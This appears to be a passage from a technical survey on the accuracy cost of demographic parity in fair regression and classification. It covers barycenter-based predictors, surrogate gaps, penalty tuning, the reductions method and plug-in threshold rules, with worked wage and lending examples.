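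The weights can differ from the population shares. Suppose group 0 makes up 20% of the workforce and averages $10 an hour, while group 1 averages $14. With population shares as weights, the common average is $13.20, so group 0's average rises by $3.20 and group 1's falls by $0.80. Equal weights give $12, and inverse weights give $10.80. Chzhen and Schreuder leave this choice to the user. Only the population shares keep the wage bill constant in this example, since the average wage was already $13.20.

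All of this requires an attribute-aware model, because the formula uses each person's rank in their own group. A companion paper, *An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity* (Chzhen and Schreuder, 2020), examines what an attribute-blind model can do. In one of its examples, the features are normally distributed in both groups, with different means and spreads. A linear attribute-aware model can satisfy parity there, but a linear blind model can do so only by predicting the same number for everybody. Chzhen and Schreuder also constructed a non-linear blind rule that satisfies parity, but considered it unsuitable for real use because, like the blind rule for yes/no decisions, it depends on guessing each person's group.

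### The whole curve

The best possible curve between no constraint and exact parity has a simple formula. Chzhen and Schreuder define the unfairness U(f) as the average squared Wasserstein distance from each group's predictions to the barycenter. For two groups this is p₀p₁W², where W is the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' predictions. By the argument above, exact parity adds U(f*) to the error, so unfairness and added error are in the same units.

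Now suppose the firm allows a share α of the original unfairness, so that U(f) may be at most αU(f*). The best predictor is a mixture of the unconstrained predictor and the one at exact parity:

f_α = √α f* + (1 − √α) g

At every rank, mixing shrinks each group's distance from the barycenter by the factor √α. The squared distance shrinks by α, which uses up the allowance exactly. Each prediction has moved a fraction 1 − √α of the way from f* to g, so the added squared error is

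E(f_α − f*)² = (1 − √α)² U(f*)

No other predictor does better, because of the triangle inequality. The square root of U(f*) is the distance from f* to the nearest predictor with exact parity. Stopping at some other predictor f on the way can't make the trip shorter than the direct route, so

√(added error of f) + √U(f) ≥ √U(f*)

If U(f) is at most αU(f*), the added error is at least (1 − √α)²U(f*), which is what the mixture achieves.

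With two groups and a tolerance δ on the Wasserstein distance between them, the trade-off function is

T(δ) = T(W) + p₀p₁(W − δ)², for δ between 0 and W

where W is now the distance under f*. The worked example for yes/no predictions also had a quadratic cost, but only because its class probabilities were uniform. Here the cost is quadratic whatever the two distributions look like, and W is the only thing the firm needs to know about them to work out the added error at every tolerance.

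Suppose the two groups are equal in size, and their best wage predictions are normally distributed with means of $10 and $14 and the same standard deviation. The predictions differ by $4 at every rank, so W is 4 and exact parity raises the mean squared error by at least ¼ × 16 = 4 squared dollars.

| Share of unfairness allowed, α | Group means | Difference, δ | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
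| 1 | $10.00 and $14.00 | $4.00 | 0 |
| 1/2 | $10.59 and $13.41 | $2.83 | 0.34 |
| 1/4 | $11.00 and $13.00 | $2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/100 | $11.80 and $12.20 | $0.40 | 3.24 |
| 0 | $12.00 and $12.00 | 0 | 4.00 |

Chzhen and Schreuder stress that halving the unfairness adds less than a tenth as much squared error as exact parity does. That is correct, but less impressive than it sounds, because they measure unfairness as a squared distance. At α = 1/2, the groups' average wages are still $2.83 apart. Halving the wage difference requires α = 1/4 and adds a quarter as much squared error as exact parity. For the same reason, the increase in error from removing the last 1% of the unfairness looks very large. Removing it adds 0.76 to the squared error, but it also closes the last 40 cents of the wage difference.

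Some training methods minimise the squared error plus λ times the unfairness instead of limiting the unfairness directly. Chzhen and Schreuder show that this gives the same curve, with α = 1/(1 + λ)², so λ = 1 corresponds to the row with α = 1/4.

In this example, exact parity raises the mean squared error by 4 whatever standard deviation the groups share, but the unconstrained KS distance falls from 0.95 to 0.38 as that standard deviation rises from $1 to $4. If the groups' standard deviations differ, W² is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. With standard deviations of $1 and $3, for instance, exact parity raises the error by 5.

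The cost also has a floor. W is at least the difference between the groups' mean predictions, and under f* these equal the groups' mean outcomes. The cost of exact parity is therefore at least

p₀p₁ × (difference in mean outcomes)²

however poor the features are. For yes/no predictions, noisy labels could make parity nearly free even when base rates differed widely. Under squared error this can't happen to an attribute-aware model, because it can always predict each group's average.

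The (1 − √α)² law applies to squared error. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) characterises the best predictor at exact parity for a wide range of other losses, including the pinball loss, which is used to predict quantiles, and the Huber loss, which limits the influence of outliers.

### What a finite sample adds

A real firm doesn't know f*, so it pays for estimation as well as for parity. Chzhen and Schreuder prove a lower bound for any method that reliably keeps the unfairness within the share α. In the worst case over the populations considered, there is a fixed positive probability that the squared distance from f* is at least the larger of two quantities:

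- the error that the best unconstrained method would make with the same amount of data
- (1 − √α)² U(f*)

More data reduces only the first. For a linear model with p features, K groups, n observations and noise variance σ², the first is of order σ²(p + K)/n. Chzhen and Schreuder constructed an estimator that matches the overall bound up to a constant factor.

Their simulations had 10 features, 5 groups, 500 observations and a noise variance of 1, which makes the estimation term about 0.03. In one simulated population, exact parity added 4 to the error, as in the wage example, and halving the unfairness added 0.34, far more than the estimation term. In another, exact parity added 0.25 and halving the unfairness added only 0.02, about the same as the estimation term. When estimates were plugged directly into the formula for f_α, the predictions exceeded the unfairness limit in almost half of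 the simulated samples. Their estimator therefore aims for a somewhat stricter limit than the one requested, which further reduces accuracy.

For models of any kind, they propose a correction applied after training:

1. Train an ordinary regression model on labelled data.
2. Use it to predict for a further sample of people from each group, whose outcomes need not be known. Add a tiny random number to each prediction to break ties, and split each group's predictions into two halves.
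3. For a new person, find the rank of their prediction in the first half of their own group.
4. Look up the predictions at that rank in the second half of every group, and take the weighted average.
5. Mix the result with the original prediction, using the weights 1 − √α and √α.

Without the last step, the method satisfies parity exactly for any base model and any population, but only on average over the random samples used for the correction. A firm that runs it once gets one corrected model, which may not satisfy parity exactly. For their very similar earlier method, Chzhen and colleagues proved that the expected KS distance of such a model is at most 6/√(N + 1), where N is the number of unlabelled people in the smaller group. This bound is 0.06 with 10,000 people, but 0.35 with 300, which is too weak to be of much use.

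The accuracy guarantees need more assumptions. Both papers require the density of each group's best predictions to stay above some positive level throughout its range, which excludes even the normal distributions in the wage example. Chzhen and colleagues suspect that this condition comes from their proof rather than the problem itself, since the method did well on varied data.

In *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing*, Fukuchi (2025) replaced it with a weaker condition. He measured error as the distance from g, the best predictor at exact parity, which leaves out the accuracy lost to parity. He proved that the lowest achievable worst-case error is at least that of ordinary regression, and at most a constant times that error plus a term for estimating how each group's predictions must move. The analysis by Chzhen and colleagues could not show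 the error shrinking faster than 1/√n. Fukuchi's extra term shrinks roughly as n^(−2γ/(2γ+1)), where γ measures how smooth the required moves are. With γ = 2, a hundred times more data divides this term by about 40, compared with 10 at a rate of 1/√n.

When the ordinary regression problem is the harder part, as is common with images or text, requiring parity slows learning by at most a constant factor. Fukuchi also shows that correcting an optimal ordinary model after training is enough to achieve this. His method may be difficult to compute, however, and it guarantees parity only in the limit of large samples.

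### The CRIME experiment

Both of the earlier papers tested their corrections on CRIME, a dataset of 1,994 American communities. The task is to predict each community's rate of violent crime, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Chzhen and colleagues split the communities into two groups by the percentage of black residents. The mean crime rate was 0.35 in the 970 communities of one group and 0.13 in the 1,024 of the other. They trained on 70% of the data, tested on the rest and averaged the results over 30 random splits:

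| Base model | Squared error before | Squared error after | KS before | KS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised linear regression | 0.033 | 0.041 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Kernel regression | 0.024 | 0.034 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| Random forest | 0.020 | 0.033 | 0.45 | 0.08 |

The remaining KS distances are partly sampling noise. With about 300 test communities in each group, even a predictor with exact parity would have a measured KS distance of about 0.07 by chance.

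The difference in mean crime rates is 0.22, so by the formula for the floor, exact parity must add at least about 0.25 × 0.22² = 0.012 to the lowest achievable squared error. The random forest's error rose by 0.013. The close agreement is partly luck, since each error varied by 0.002 or 0.003 between splits, but it suggests that the correction lost little more accuracy than it had to. The other two models' errors rose less, by 0.010 and 0.008, but those models started from worse predictions and ended no better than the forest.

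Chzhen and colleagues emphasise that the relative gain in fairness exceeds the relative loss in accuracy. For the random forest, the KS distance fell by 82% and the squared error rose by 65%. These percentages describe different quantities, so comparing them can't show that the exchange was worthwhile. A competing method by Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, also applied to a random forest, reached a squared error of 0.029 and a KS distance of 0.13, and neither method's result dominates the other's.

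Chzhen and Schreuder traced curves on the same data by varying α. They averaged the results over 100 random splits, with 50% of the data for training, 30% for the correction and 20% for testing. The corrected random forest had the best curve throughout. Their linear estimator beat a corrected nearest-neighbour model at moderately low values of α, but it couldn't reach the smallest gaps because it shifts the groups' means without changing the shapes of their distributions.

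### Parity at chosen cutoffs only

Full parity may be stricter than necessary. Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, note that British and European pay-transparency rules require medians and quartiles, and that audits of American lenders compare approval rates at the cutoffs in use. Their method requires parity only at chosen cutoffs or ranks, and they derive the best predictor under that condition for predictions restricted to a fine grid of values.

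Equalising selection rates at a single cutoff can add much less error than equalising the whole distribution of predictions. Suppose the wage predictions in the earlier example have a standard deviation of $2 in each group, and only a cutoff of $12 matters. Without a constraint, 16% of group 0 and 84% of group 1 are above it. The way to equalise these shares with the least added error is to raise group 0's predictions between $10 and $12 to just above the cutoff, and lower group 1's predictions between $12 and $14 to just below it. Half of each group is then above $12, and the squared error rises by 0.51 instead of 4. However, about a third of each group's predictions are now almost exactly at the cutoff, and at a cutoff of $14 the selection rates are still 2% and 50%.

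Charpentier and colleagues found the same pattern on CRIME, where constraints at a few cutoffs typically reduced accuracy less than matching the whole distributions did. They warn that badly chosen cutoffs can hide disparities elsewhere, and recommend publishing the cutoffs and testing alternatives.

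## Tracing the curve by training many models

The formulas so far assume that the class probabilities, or the best numerical predictions, are known. A bank that has only past records can instead train many models, penalise each one to a different degree for its parity gap, and plot the results. The points form a method's curve. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a family of models.
2. Replace the parity gap with a smooth substitute, called a surrogate.
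3. For each value of a penalty weight λ, train a model to minimise loss + λ × surrogate gap.
4. Measure each model's error and true parity gap on data kept out of training.
5. Discard the dominated models.

### The model family and the surrogate

Logistic regression, which scores an applicant by adding up weighted features, is the simplest family. Its usual training loss is convex, so without a fairness penalty, repeated runs reach the same best model. A neural network can capture more complicated patterns, but two runs with the same λ may produce different models. Decision trees often suit tabular records, but they can't be trained by gradient descent, so they need the reductions method described below.

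Gradient descent adjusts a model in small steps that follow the slope of the loss. The parity gap has no useful slope, because a small change in an applicant's score changes no decision until the score crosses the cutoff. A surrogate therefore replaces each yes/no decision with a smooth function φ of the score t, measured from the cutoff:

surrogate gap = | average φ(t) in group 1 − average φ(t) in group 0 |

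The choice of φ matters a great deal. Suppose half of group 1 scores +1 and half scores −1, while 10% of group 0 scores +9 and the rest −1. The bank approves everyone with a positive score.

| Function φ(t) | Group 1 average | Group 0 average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step: 1 if t > 0, otherwise 0 (the true selection rate) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Linear: t | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hinge: max(t + 1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
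| Sigmoid: 1/(1 + e^(−t)) | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Steeper sigmoid: 1/(1 + e^(−5t)) | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.39 |

The linear and hinge surrogates are exactly zero even though the true gap is 40 points, because a few very high scores in group 0 offset the many refusals. In *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found such extreme scores in 7.6% of the test records in Adult and 5.1% in COMPAS, and the model approved almost all of these records. In their experiments, a steep sigmoid gave smaller parity gaps than the unbounded surrogates, and its results varied less between runs.

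The linear surrogate keeps the training problem convex for a linear model, which makes it easier to solve, but the solution can still be useless. *Fair and Accurate Regression* (2024) gives an example in which two convex surrogates led to a model close to the trivial one that ignores every feature.

With a bounded surrogate, a small surrogate gap also guarantees a small true gap if every φ(t) is within γ of 0 or 1. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, give the limit on the true gap as ε + γ for a surrogate gap of ε, which is slightly too tight. If γ = 0.25, a third of group 1 has φ = 0.75 and the rest almost 0, and everyone in group 0 has φ = 0.25, the surrogate gap is practically zero. But the true gap is 33 percentage points, above their limit of about 25. The limit (ε + γ)/(1 − γ) always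 holds, and the two limits are nearly the same when γ is small.

Steeper functions reduce γ, but Yao and colleagues warn that they also flatten the slope away from the cutoff, which makes training harder. Khatti and colleagues didn't run into this problem. They set limits on the ratio of selection rates, as in the four-fifths rule, and trained models on Adult and on Law School, a set of American law students' records. With an ordinary sigmoid, the models missed the requested ratio by a wide margin. Multiplying the scores by 50 before applying the sigmoid made the ratios match closely.

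### Penalty weights, held-out data and dominated models

If the surrogate were perfect, λ would equal t, the weight on the gap in the threshold rule. Evenly spaced values of λ therefore work badly. In the worked example with uniform class probabilities, t never exceeds 0.1, so eleven evenly spaced values of λ from 0 to 1 would produce the unconstrained model once and the exact-parity model ten times.

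Wei and Niethammer (2021), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, space their weights roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. They first rescale the loss and the unfairness measure to comparable ranges, using the lowest and highest values from two preliminary runs that each optimize one objective alone.

Instead of a penalty, the bank can use a constraint, which lets it state the tolerance directly. Khatti and colleagues favour constraints because the gap varies irregularly with λ, so tuning λ takes many runs. Each constrained run takes slightly more computation. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, combine the two approaches by setting a budget for the squared surrogate gap and adjusting the penalty during training. They applied this to models trained to withstand deliberately altered inputs. Averaged over random seeds, a tighter budget reduced both the gap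 and accuracy in all eight combinations of model and attack. At one intermediate budget, the gap was about half its unconstrained size.

Step 4 needs new data because a model can satisfy parity on its training records and violate it on other records. Step 5 adds another bias if the bank uses the same data to discard dominated models and to report the curve, because the remaining models were selected partly by chance. Choosing the models on a separate validation set avoids this. Wei and Niethammer instead pooled the test results of 100 random splits and kept the undominated points, so their plotted curves are somewhat optimistic.

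### The reductions method

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) shows how to trace the curve without a surrogate for the gap. The method works with any learning program that accepts a different weight for each mistake. It sets up a game between a learner, which minimizes the sum of errors and penalties, and an opponent, which sets the penalties to maximize that sum. With two groups, the penalties add an amount to the sum for each approval in one group and subtract a matching amount for each approval in the other.

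1. The opponent sets the charges, which are zero in the first round.
2. The learner trains a classifier that minimises errors plus charges.
3. The opponent compares the selection rates and raises the charge on the group that the classifier selects too often.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither could gain more than a small amount ν by departing from their average choice so far.
5. For each new applicant, the bank picks one of the trained classifiers at random and uses its decision.

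Suppose the groups are equal in size, and approval adds 0.2 to the loss in group 1 and subtracts 0.2 in group 0. For a past borrower in group 1 who repaid, refusal has a loss of 1 and approval a loss of 0.2, so the learner treats the record as a "yes" with weight 0.8. A defaulter in group 1 becomes a "no" with weight 1.2. In group 0, borrowers who repaid get weight 1.2 and defaulters get 0.8. Given the true class probabilities, the learner's best response would be a threshold of 0.6 for group 1 and 0.4 for group 0, the same thresholds that give exact parity in the worked example.

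The random choice in step 5 matters because a single classifier may be unable to hit the target. For the bank that knows who will repay, where the gap is 20 points, the perfect predictor is the learner's best response while the charge is below 1. Once the charge exceeds 1, the best response is to approve all of group 0 and none of group 1, which gives a gap of 100 points the other way and an error of 60%. Using the perfect predictor with probability 5/6 and the other classifier with probability 1/6 gives exact parity with an error of 10%, the lowest possible at parity.

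Agarwal and colleagues proved that the game ends after at most 16B² ln 5/ν² rounds for two groups, where B is a cap on the total penalty. The resulting error exceeds the lowest attainable one by at most 2ν plus sampling error, and the parity violation exceeds the limit by at most (1 + 2ν)/B plus sampling error. With B = 10 and ν = 0.01, these bounds allow 26 million rounds and an excess violation of 10 points. The theorem establishes that the method converges, but its bound on the number of rounds is too loose for estimating how long a real run will take. It also assumes that step 2 finds the best classifier in the family, but logistic regression minimises a smooth loss instead of the weighted error.

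They tested the reductions method on Adult, COMPAS, the law students' records and a Dutch census, using logistic regression and boosted decision trees. Within statistical uncertainty, it matched or dominated three older approaches. Relabelling training examples near the decision boundary often gave dominated models. Reweighting the examples gave undominated models but often left a substantial parity gap. Adjusting a finished model's outputs removed the gap but sometimes gave a higher error than the reductions method. Their violation measure compares each group's selection rate with the overall rate, so for two groups of equal size it is half the parity gap.

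The method takes a lot of computation because every round trains a classifier. *FIFA* (2022) points out that the bank must also store all of these classifiers to make predictions, which is impractical for large neural networks. Agarwal and colleagues offer a simpler version that tries a grid of penalties and keeps one ordinary classifier for each. On test data, its results were very close to those of the full method. The grid has one dimension with two groups but three with four groups, and they considered the computation for four groups prohibitive.

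### Points that a linear penalty cannot reach

Minimising error + λ × gap amounts to sliding a straight line towards the attainable points until it touches one. If the attainable set is convex, each point of the frontier has a line that touches it. The best possible curve comes from a convex set because lotteries are allowed. A family of models without lotteries may have a frontier that is not convex.

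The bank's model B has an error of 13% and a gap of 10 points, and model D has an error of 16% and a gap of 2 points. If the bank also trains a model E with an error of 15% and a gap of 8 points, no model dominates E. But E has a lower penalised error than B only if λ is above 1, and a lower one than D only if λ is below 1/6. No λ meets both conditions, so a linear penalty never selects E.

Wei and Niethammer use Chebyshev scalarisation, which minimises the larger of two weighted shortfalls:

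max { (1 − λ) × rescaled loss, λ × rescaled unfairness }

Error and gap are each measured from the lowest value attainable on its own, which among the bank's models is 12% for error and 2 points for the gap. If a point of gap counts half as much as a point of error, E's larger shortfall is 3, compared with 4 for B, 4 for D and 9 for A, so the method returns E. With suitable weights it can reach every point on the frontier, but it can also return points that tie with a frontier point on one measure and are worse on the other.

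The advantage disappears if the bank is willing to choose between models at random. If B and D favour the same group, using B with probability 3/4 and D otherwise gives a gap of 8 points and an error of 13.75%, which dominates E.

A convex curve doesn't guarantee evenly spread points either. On the perfect predictor's straight-line curve, every λ below 1/2 gives the unconstrained model, every λ above 1/2 gives exact parity, and at exactly 1/2 all the points tie. Penalising the squared gap instead separates the points, because each λ above 1.25 then has its own minimum at δ = 1/(4λ).

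### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces the surrogate with a second network, the adversary, which learns to predict the sensitive attribute from the model's prediction. The model learns to predict the label accurately while increasing the adversary's error, and a weight β sets the balance between these two goals.

Wei and Niethammer compared this with their Chebyshev method on three tasks: Adult with sex as the sensitive attribute, Adult with race, and recidivism records. For each method, they trained models with 15 weights on 100 random splits, which gave 1,500 candidates per task. The better version of their method produced 44, 33 and 89 undominated points on the three tasks, compared with 13, 9 and 27 for adversarial training.

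This is weak evidence that the Chebyshev method finds better models. A method can have many undominated points that are all worse than a rival's few. The counts also use a causal measure of unfairness rather than the parity gap, and Wei and Niethammer's method trained on that measure directly while the adversary did not. The study didn't include a linear penalty on the same measure, so it can't show that Chebyshev scalarisation works better than a linear penalty in practice.

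A more basic problem with adversaries is that a failed guess shows only that this particular adversary couldn't find the attribute. Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021) examined this problem in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*. They studied methods that turn each person's features into a new representation, which any later classifier must use. With two adversarial methods, a classifier with the same design as the adversary could predict sex from the representation only after a routine rescaling of the numbers. Classifiers trained on some of these representations had larger parity gaps than a network trained with no fairness measure.

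### Moving from one optimum to the next

Training every model from scratch wastes computation, because neighbouring points on the curve usually come from similar models. Gupta and colleagues trained one model for 200 passes over the data, then changed the penalty weight slightly and trained for 20 more passes, repeating this step 29 times. This produced 30 points in 780 passes instead of 6,000, and the curve was equally good. A poor starting model may affect all the later ones, so it makes sense to train a few models from scratch as a check.

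*Pareto Efficient Fairness in Supervised Learning* (Kamani, Forsati and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that sets the weights on loss and unfairness automatically. At each step it computes the slopes of both measures and searches for a direction in which both fall. If there is none, no small change can improve both, and the model is a candidate for the frontier. The user then states a preferred ratio between the two objectives, and the method moves along the frontier towards it, recording the models it passes. For neural networks, a candidate may still be dominated by a quite different model.

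Taufiq and colleagues go further and train a single network that takes λ as an input.

### Recognising a failed curve

Clumps of points with long gaps between them usually mean the weights are badly spaced. Wei and Niethammer's parity plots had distinct clumps, and many different weights gave nearly identical models. Adding weights between those that produced two distant points may fill the gap, unless the frontier is non-convex or straight there.

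If the surrogate gap falls to nearly zero but the true gap on the training data doesn't, the surrogate approximates the true gap poorly. If both are small in training but the true gap is large on new data, the model has probably overfitted. *Fair and Accurate Regression* describes a case of this where training places many people's scores almost exactly at the cutoff, so slight changes in the data restore the gap.

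A third sign is a gap that grows as λ grows. Let models 1 and 2 be the true minimisers for weights λ₁ < λ₂. Each is at least as good as the other at its own weight, and adding the two inequalities gives

(λ₂ − λ₁) × (surrogate gap 2 − surrogate gap 1) ≤ 0

so the surrogate gap can't rise. If it does, training has missed an optimum. Khatti and colleagues found that stronger penalties didn't always reduce unfairness on Law School, and they blamed the growing difficulty of the optimisation.

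The most useful check needs no further training. The bank can use its unconstrained model for a random subset of applicants and either accept or refuse all the others. If it refuses a random half of applicants, the gap halves, and the error is the average of the model's error and the error of refusing everybody. A trained model with a higher error at the same gap is not worth using. This check doesn't work for the four-fifths rule, because refusing more people at random leaves the ratio of selection rates unchanged.

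A result from Khatti and colleagues shows why a constant prediction is a good benchmark. On Adult, their network classified 81.4% of people correctly under the four-fifths constraint, but only 75.7% when they added a second fairness constraint. With both constraints, it was right for 69.3% of men and 88.8% of women. Predicting a low income for everybody would trivially satisfy both constraints and be right for about 69% of men and 89% of women, so the second constraint had removed almost all the benefit of having a model.

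### Comparing two curves by their area

When two methods' curves cross, neither is better at every tolerance. Gupta and colleagues summarise each curve in one number, the area over the parity-accuracy curve, as follows:

1. Subtract from each model's accuracy the accuracy of always predicting the more common label.
2. Discard models whose gap exceeds the difference in base rates, and then all dominated models.
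3. Give each tolerance the accuracy of the best remaining model that meets it, and zero if there is none. Add up the area under these steps.
4. Divide by the area that a perfect predictor would achieve if it changed as few correct decisions as possible to meet each tolerance.

In the bank example with models A, B and D, always predicting the same label is right half the time. D is 34 points more accurate than that and covers tolerances from 2 to 10 points. B is 37 points more accurate than the same baseline and covers tolerances from 10 to 20 points. The area is therefore 8 × 34 + 10 × 37 = 642. The perfect predictor's area is 900, so the score is 642 / 900 ≈ 0.71.

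Gupta and colleagues compared their own method, FCRL, which limits an estimate of how much a representation reveals about the attribute, with five others. These are some of their scores on Adult, by the type of classifier that used the representations:

| Method | Logistic regression | Small neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCRL | 0.309 | 0.307 | 0.303 |
| MIFR (partly adversarial) | 0.221 | 0.251 | 0.231 |
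| CVIB (not adversarial) | 0.192 | 0.182 | 0.166 |
| LAFTR (adversarial) | 0.235 | 0.155 | 0.089 |
| MaxEnt-ARL (adversarial) | 0.180 | 0.144 | 0.110 |
| Adversarial Forgetting | 0.092 | 0.087 | 0.025 |

FCRL comes first in every column. LAFTR, however, drops from second to fifth when a random forest replaces logistic regression, so a ranking based on one type of classifier would have been misleading.

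The score also depends on how many models the researcher trains, since more points fill in the steps. If the bank mixed A, B, D and a constant prediction at random, its score would rise from 0.71 to 0.77 even though none of its models had improved. But Adversarial Forgetting didn't score higher than LAFTR, although Gupta and colleagues tried 90 settings for it and only 10 for LAFTR. The area also gives equal weight to all tolerances up to the difference in base rates. MIFR was competitive with FCRL at small gaps and fell behind only at larger ones, which would hardly matter to a bank with a strict tolerance.

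### How the newest methods compare

The methods from 2025 and 2026 mostly address particular weaknesses of older ones, and no common benchmark ranks them all. Khatti and colleagues' constraints are better than a penalty at hitting a requested limit. Their claim of higher accuracy is less certain, because they constrained the ratio of selection rates but penalised the squared difference.

For numerical predictions, Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026), in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, penalise only differences in the average prediction across values of the sensitive attribute. A second model estimates these averages while the first one trains, so the attribute can consist of several continuous numbers. On data built from 21 regression tasks, and on crime records with a ten-part demographic attribute, the trade-offs were as good as or better than those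 of adversarial training and older penalties. The comparison used the measure that the new method minimises, which gave it an advantage because several of the other methods are designed for the stricter goal of equal distributions. However, the other methods could use more of the labelled data for accuracy.

*Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) criticises penalties for a different reason. In its experiments, increasing the penalty led to models that were not Pareto optimal in the groups' losses, meaning that another model could have lowered one group's loss without raising any other's. This frontier of group losses differs from the frontier between accuracy and statistical parity, on which an optimal model may well raise the error in both groups.

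Sakata and Fukuchi train a network only once, so that its features suit later adjustment of the group thresholds. They report trade-offs comparable to, and sometimes better than, those of methods that retrain for every tolerance. Wilms and Heitz compared an older training method by Liu and Vicente, which follows the gradients of loss and unfairness together, with a frontier computed from a logistic regression's predicted probabilities. On the Adult dataset, the trained models' points were scattered, and the computed frontier clearly dominated them.

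## Computing the curve from predicted probabilities

A bank with good estimates of the class probabilities can compute the whole curve from one model, without retraining for each point. At every tolerance, the threshold rule gives the best decision for each applicant using only their class probability η and their group. The bank therefore needs only a list of each applicant's predicted probability and group.

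The list is enough because it determines both the error and the gap. The chance that a decision is wrong depends only on η, so averaging these chances over all applicants gives the expected error. The approvals in each group give the gap. Income and education matter only through their effect on η. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, point out that such methods suit medicine and other fields where privacy concerns make the records unavailable. They study the case without a parity constraint, in which the lowest error is the average of min(η, 1 − η). A soft label is a probability attached to a case, while a hard label is a 0 or 1.

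### The plug-in rule

Zeng and colleagues put estimated probabilities into the formula for the group thresholds:

1. Fit any model that predicts the class probability from the features and the group.
2. Estimate p₁ and p₀ as the groups' shares of the data.
3. For a trial value of t, approve everyone whose predicted probability exceeds 1/2 + (2a − 1)t/(2p_a), and measure the gap.
4. Search for the t closest to 0 at which the gap is within the tolerance δ.

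To draw the whole curve, the bank raises t in small steps until the gap reaches zero. Testing each value only requires comparing stored probabilities with two thresholds, so testing a thousand values takes less time than training one more model. Steps 2 to 4 need no labels, so the bank can set its thresholds on current applicants, who have not yet repaid or defaulted.

Zeng and colleagues tested the rule on artificial data for which they could calculate the true class probabilities. They fitted a logistic regression to 10,000 cases and measured the results on 5,000 others:

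| Tolerance δ | Best possible accuracy | Accuracy of the plug-in rule | Gap of the plug-in rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.7% | 72.2% | 1.3 points |
| 10 points | 73.6% | 73.6% | 10.0 points |
| 20 points | 74.6% | 74.6% | 20.0 points |
| 30 points | 75.3% | 75.3% | 30.0 points |

This test was easy because logistic regression is the right kind of model for these data. The experiment on the Adult dataset used a small neural network and 50 random splits. For tolerances of 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16 points, the average gaps were 0.6, 4.0, 8.2, 12.2 and 15.8 points.

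The search can reach the requested gap however bad the predicted probabilities are, because it counts approvals in each group, so reaching the gap doesn't show that the probabilities are right. Wrong probabilities increase the error, because they lead the rule to reverse the wrong decisions. Without a parity constraint, the extra error is at most twice the average distance between the predicted and true probabilities. A wrong decision occurs only when the predicted probability and the true probability η lie on opposite sides of 1/2. It adds |2η − 1| to the expected error, which is at most twice the distance between the two probabilities.

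*A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* extends this kind of bound to parity constraints and finds that the extra error is more sensitive to inaccurate probabilities when the tolerance is small. A measured curve may therefore rise more steeply near exact parity than the best possible curve. The same paper describes a disagreement about whether correcting a finished model is good enough. Woodworth and colleagues constructed cases in which correction does worse than training with the constraint, because the model family doesn't contain the true probabilities. But in a study of real data, Cruz and Hardt found that correction after training gave better trade-offs.

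Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness*, show that correction is nearly optimal if the model is suitably multicalibrated. A model is calibrated if, among the people to whom it assigns a probability of 0.7, 70% have a positive label, and likewise for every other probability. It is multicalibrated if this also holds within many subgroups, which may overlap. A bank can use one such model to derive classifiers for many different fairness constraints without further labels. Fitting the model takes about as much data and computation as solving one constrained problem.

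An attribute-blind curve also requires an estimate of q, the probability that a person belongs to group 1. Errors in that estimate can leave a parity gap, which *A Unified Post-Processing Framework* bounds by the multicalibration error of the group predictions.

### Estimating the best possible curve from soft labels

Testing the plug-in rule on labelled data gives the curve that a method achieves, which can lie well above the best possible one. Sharma and colleagues try to estimate the best possible curve by using the predicted probabilities to calculate the error as well as to make the decisions. Their input is a list of soft labels c and groups a, and they write λ instead of t.

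1. Split the list at random into two parts.
2. In the first part, estimate the group shares and the average soft label.
3. Choose a t between 0 and the larger group's share. Set the thresholds to 1/2 + (2a − 1)t/(2p_a), and cut them off at 0 and 1.
4. In the second part, measure the gap between the shares of each group at or above its threshold.
5. Estimate the error as the average soft label from step 2 plus the average, over everyone in the second part, of 1 − 2c for those approved and 0 for those refused.
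6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for other values of t, using bisection to approach a particular tolerance.

If group 0 starts with the higher selection rate, t runs from 0 down to minus the larger share.

In the worked example with uniform class probabilities, t = 0.05 gives thresholds of 0.45 for group 0 and 0.55 for group 1. The rule approves 43.75% of group 0 and 56.25% of group 1, a gap of 12.5 points. In group 0, approved members have an average class probability of 0.625, so 37.5% of approvals are mistakes. Refused members average 0.225, so 22.5% of refusals are mistakes. The error rate for group 0 is therefore 0.4375 × 0.375 + 0.5625 × 0.225 = 29.06%. Group 1 is the mirror image and has the same error rate, so the overall error is also 29.06%, as in the earlier table.

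Bisection finds this t without knowing it in advance. It starts with the interval from 0 to 0.5, tries the midpoint and keeps the half that must contain the answer. Since the gap never rises with t, a gap above the tolerance means that t is too small. For a tolerance of 12.5 points, the first five trials are as follows, with a minus sign where group 0 has the higher selection rate:

| Trial t | Thresholds, groups 0 and 1 | Gap | Next interval |
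|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.75 | −37.5 points | 0 to 0.25 |
| 0.125 | 0.375 and 0.625 | −6.25 points | 0 to 0.125 |
| 0.0625 | 0.438 and 0.563 | 9.4 points | 0 to 0.0625 |
| 0.0313 | 0.469 and 0.531 | 17.2 points | 0.0313 to 0.0625 |
| 0.0469 | 0.453 and 0.547 | 13.3 points | 0.0469 to 0.0625 |

After ten trials the interval is 0.0005 wide.

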